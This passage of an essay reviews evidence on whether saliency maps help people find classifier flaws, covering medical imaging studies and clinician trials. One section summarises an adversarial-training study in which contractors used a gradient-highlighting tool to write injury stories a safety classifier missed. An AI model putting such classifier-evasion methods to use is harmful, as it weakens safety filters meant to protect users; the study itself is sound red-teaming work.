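The maps probably helped, since the number of students who mentioned snow more than doubled. But 17 students had not trusted the classifier before they saw a map, and 12 had already thought of the snow. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs again without maps, so part of the change may come from the second look. Every student saw all ten maps, including those for the two revealing mistakes, so no one had to judge the classifier from a single map.

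### Whether examples would be enough

The researchers' own check on 60 photographs didn't require maps. Stephen Casper, who led the trojan benchmark, argues that people generally don't need maps to learn which features matter in inputs they already have, because they can go through test examples and notice which features go with which outputs. He also argues that maps can't help much with inputs very different from those examples. In 2023 he knew of no study that had compared using maps with looking at examples.

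The 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues came close, because all participants saw examples with known outcomes and only half also saw maps of those examples. The maps helped slightly, but with predicting outputs rather than finding faults.

*Why Should I Trust You?* discusses 20 newsgroups, a collection of online messages whose headers and authors' names reveal the topic. In an earlier study by other researchers, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these messages and still missed this problem.

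The LIME researchers trained one classifier on the original messages about atheism and Christianity and another on a cleaned version. The first scored higher on the ordinary test set (94.0% vs. 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% vs. 69.0%). People who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at choosing the better one. This is encouraging, but the two studies set different tasks, so they don't show that maps work better than examples. Testing on the new web pages also showed which classifier was better, without any maps.

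I find it more convincing that a map can suggest which test to run. There are countless ways to edit an X-ray, and the maps led DeGrave and colleagues to try editing the markers and shoulders, much as maps had pointed to the source tag on the horse photographs. If the map is misleading, the edit will usually show it, and the researcher has lost only some time. But someone who tests only the highlighted areas will miss any fault that the map doesn't show.

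The two approaches also become more alike as the testing becomes more systematic. For example, covering each region of a picture in turn and recording the network's output produces an occlusion map.

### Finding text that fools a classifier

Casper grants one exception, in which attributions helped people learn something new about a model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a language classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss.

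A tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool also listed possible replacements, sorted by how much they lowered the classifier's injury score. The table gives the average time to find a successful example, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
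| Retrained on earlier successful attacks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool reduced the time needed by 35% to 41%, but Ziegler and colleagues didn't measure how much of that reduction came from the highlighting. The list of replacements may have mattered more, because it showed directly which edits would work.

The contractors in this experiment didn't have to infer from a map whether a prediction was correct, because they knew when they had described an injury. They could also see immediately from the classifier's score whether an edit had worked, so a poor highlight did little harm. Casper points out that the method still took a lot of human effort and searched only for variations on existing examples. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters.

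### Maps and radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often check whether a map highlights the area a radiologist would mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven attribution methods this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), using ten kinds of finding in CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and other radiologists drew a second set to show how well radiologists agree with each other.

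Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second set of outlines. Its brightest point fell inside the reference 29.4% less often than the point chosen by radiologists. The results varied widely by condition, with overlap 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

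Low resolution may explain some of the gap. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map covers a square about 143 pixels across, which is too coarse to outline a small lesion.

Disagreement with a radiologist can also be the fault of the model. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung either from the lung itself or from the drain that doctors use to treat it:

| | Network relies on the lung | Network relies on the drain |
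|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | Highlights the lung | Highlights the drain and exposes the fault |
| Unfaithful map | May highlight something else and raise a false alarm | May highlight the lung and hide the fault |

Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match can come from a bad model, a bad map or both, and that the score doesn't show which. For medical devices such as tubes, their network had an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point hit the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have detected the devices from something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place. The radiologists' outlines are also inexact. Even for enlarged hearts, where they agreed best, the average overlap between the two sets of outlines was 0.72.

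A map's agreement with radiologists' boxes doesn't prove that it is faithful to the network. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) introduces a method called PACE, whose maps agree better with the boxes when the test allows a loose fit. The paper also tested faithfulness by comparing the maps with occlusion maps on a 16 × 16 grid. PACE's maps agreed with the occlusion maps less than class activation maps did, for all three architectures and in every training run. The paper therefore recommends the class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, to readers who want to know why the network made a prediction.

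### The same outline for every patient

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used an unusually good control map. They averaged the radiologists' markings from the training and validation images and used the result for every patient. This map shows where a disease usually appears but contains no information about the individual patient or the network.

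They tested eight attribution methods on networks that detect collapsed lungs or pneumonia, with test sets of 1,068 and 1,486 X-rays. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the brightest pixels fall inside the marked region and cover most of it.

| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
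| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average marking | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the average marking agreed with radiologists better than every method except XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. But XRAI failed the test with random weights, and its maps were among those that depended least on what the network had learned. Even after Arun and colleagues had randomized the whole network, XRAI's maps resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other.

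Arun and colleagues also trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' maps of the same X-rays. For collapsed lungs, the SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two networks trained on the markings scored 0.976. The outlines from those networks leave most of the picture blank, which inflates their SSIM.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) found similar instability in networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina. For two of its four architectures, the median correlation between maps from retrained networks was generally between 0 and 0.25.

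Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so poor repeatability doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful. It is still a practical problem, because after a hospital updates its network, doctors might see a different explanation for the same scan even if accuracy hasn't changed.

### Clinicians with and without maps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly attribution maps. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias.

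Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested safety, for instance by checking whether clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to counter over-reliance on the model.

The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but some of that improvement comes from the predictions rather than the explanations. In one of those 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The 0.8 percentage point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In a live trial in an emergency department, 45 doctors received predictions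 with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which could also have made them faster and more accurate. Showing the radiologists half of the images with maps first would have separated the effect of the maps from the effect of a second reading.

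### Warnings at a new hospital

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested whether maps could warn of errors without a person reading them. The study used a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, both trained on X-rays from one American hospital, and examined 303,768 decisions per network across that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. When the networks reported a disease or other finding, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

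The study measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. The table gives the AUC for telling DenseNet-121's correct reports from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence here means the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold.

| Signal | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
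| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, the maps were informative by themselves, but adding them to a confidence-based error detector made the detector worse. The researchers had calibrated it at the training hospital, where reports with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi such reports were more often right. Adding the maps did not raise the AUC by more than 0.011 at any site.

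Recalibrating the detector with local labels helped in some cases. At Stanford, the maps then improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. They still didn't help detect wrong reports of disease at any site.

How much a map concentrates on the chest is a crude measure, since a map can highlight the chest and still miss the diseased part. A radiologist might notice details that this measure leaves out. But the study also cites a randomized trial in which explanations failed to offset the harm a biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

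### Flaws that nobody noticed

People write up cases where a map helped them find a flaw, but seldom cases where it didn't. Suppose researchers inspect maps of 100 faulty models, notice the flaw in five and publish those five cases. Readers will see the five successes but none of the 95 failures. Researchers can also easily leave out false alarms, such as a highlighted marker that turns out not to affect the prediction.

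Research on COVID-19 suggests what such missing cases might look like. DeGrave and colleagues list six earlier papers whose positive and negative X-rays came from separate sources. Three of the six have "explainable" or "interpretability" in their titles, so researchers interested in explanations still published models trained on such data. The titles don't show whether the explanations contained signs of a shortcut that the researchers overlooked.

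Researchers can also choose which maps to examine. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 maps, all from correctly classified images. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest and that 9% highlighted visible artifacts. Without maps from misclassified images, we can't tell whether those would have looked just as sensible.

Researchers have to start with models they know to be faulty if they want to count the flaws that people miss. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2022, using hidden hospital tags and other planted signals. Participants who had no warning did not clearly reject the faulty network, whichever maps they saw.
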